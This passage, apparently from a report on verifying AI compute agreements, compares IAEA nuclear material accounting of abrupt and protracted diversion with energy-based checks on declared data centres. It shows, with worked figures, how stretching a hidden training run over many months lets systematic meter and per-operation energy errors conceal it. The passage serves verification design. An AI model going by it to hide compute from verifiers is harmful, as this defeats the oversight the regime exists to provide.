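*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 instead of relying on simulation. This is a better test of how different types of work appear when measured at the chip, but it can't show what remains of the signal at a facility meter, which measures the combined load of thousands of chips.

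### Small losses in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with a violation that can be carried out quickly or slowly. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines abrupt diversion as removing a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action, and protracted diversion as removing the same quantity in many small amounts. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

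The IAEA uses different checks for the two. Inspections between the annual or other regular stocktakes can reveal an abrupt diversion in time to respond. How often they are needed depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon components, which ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. To detect protracted diversion, inspectors compare the plant's books with what is actually there. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

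material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left according to its records. If the measured stock is 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Any difference needs investigation at a site that stores countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, but a plant that handles powders and liquids will almost always have one because no measurement is exact. Inspectors therefore have to determine whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain.

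A small monthly loss can stay within that error every time, so the inspectors also add up the differences over several months. Both the losses and the errors accumulate. Random errors partly cancel, and if they are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of months. A systematic error, such as one from a scale that always reads slightly high, repeats every month, so its total grows in proportion to the number of months.

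The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical plant that loses 8 kg of plutonium. The random error has a standard deviation of 1 kg a month. The last column adds an unknown systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg a month. The inspectors test the total over the whole period and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Time taken to remove 8 kg | Loss per month | Detected with random error only | Detected with both errors |
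|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 kg | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 12 months | 0.67 kg | 75% | 31% |
| 24 months | 0.33 kg | 50% | 15% |

Going slowly clearly helps the evader in material accounting, because the total loss stays at 8 kg however long it takes, while the error in measuring it keeps growing. This differs from Shavit's scheme, where a sampled chip either contains a prohibited snapshot or doesn't, and another inspection can't cancel that evidence.

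The same problem arises when a verifier uses energy measurements to check whether a declared data centre is hiding a training run. Kimpson and colleagues explain in their study of energy accounting that random noise in the power meter averages out over time, but uncertainty about the energy each operation needs does not. Any error in that estimate repeats in every measurement, so the hidden work it could conceal grows with every month of operation.

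A run of 10²⁶ FLOP hidden at a 500 MW site with about 385,000 H100s would use 10% of the chips' theoretical peak capacity if it took 29 days, but only 0.8% if it took 380 days. In the study's most favourable case, the verifier couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of capacity. If that percentage applied to this site, energy accounting could reveal the 29-day run but not the 380-day one.

Testing each month separately wouldn't solve this, because the slow run is just as small a share of each month's work. Better calibration helps in both fields by reducing the systematic error. A verifier can also add checks that don't depend on a total, such as sampling chips or looking for a training rhythm. Nuclear inspectors can measure the remaining plutonium again if a result looks wrong. A finished computation can't be measured again, so a verifier who wants to recheck an earlier month needs logs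 that the chips or meters recorded at the time.
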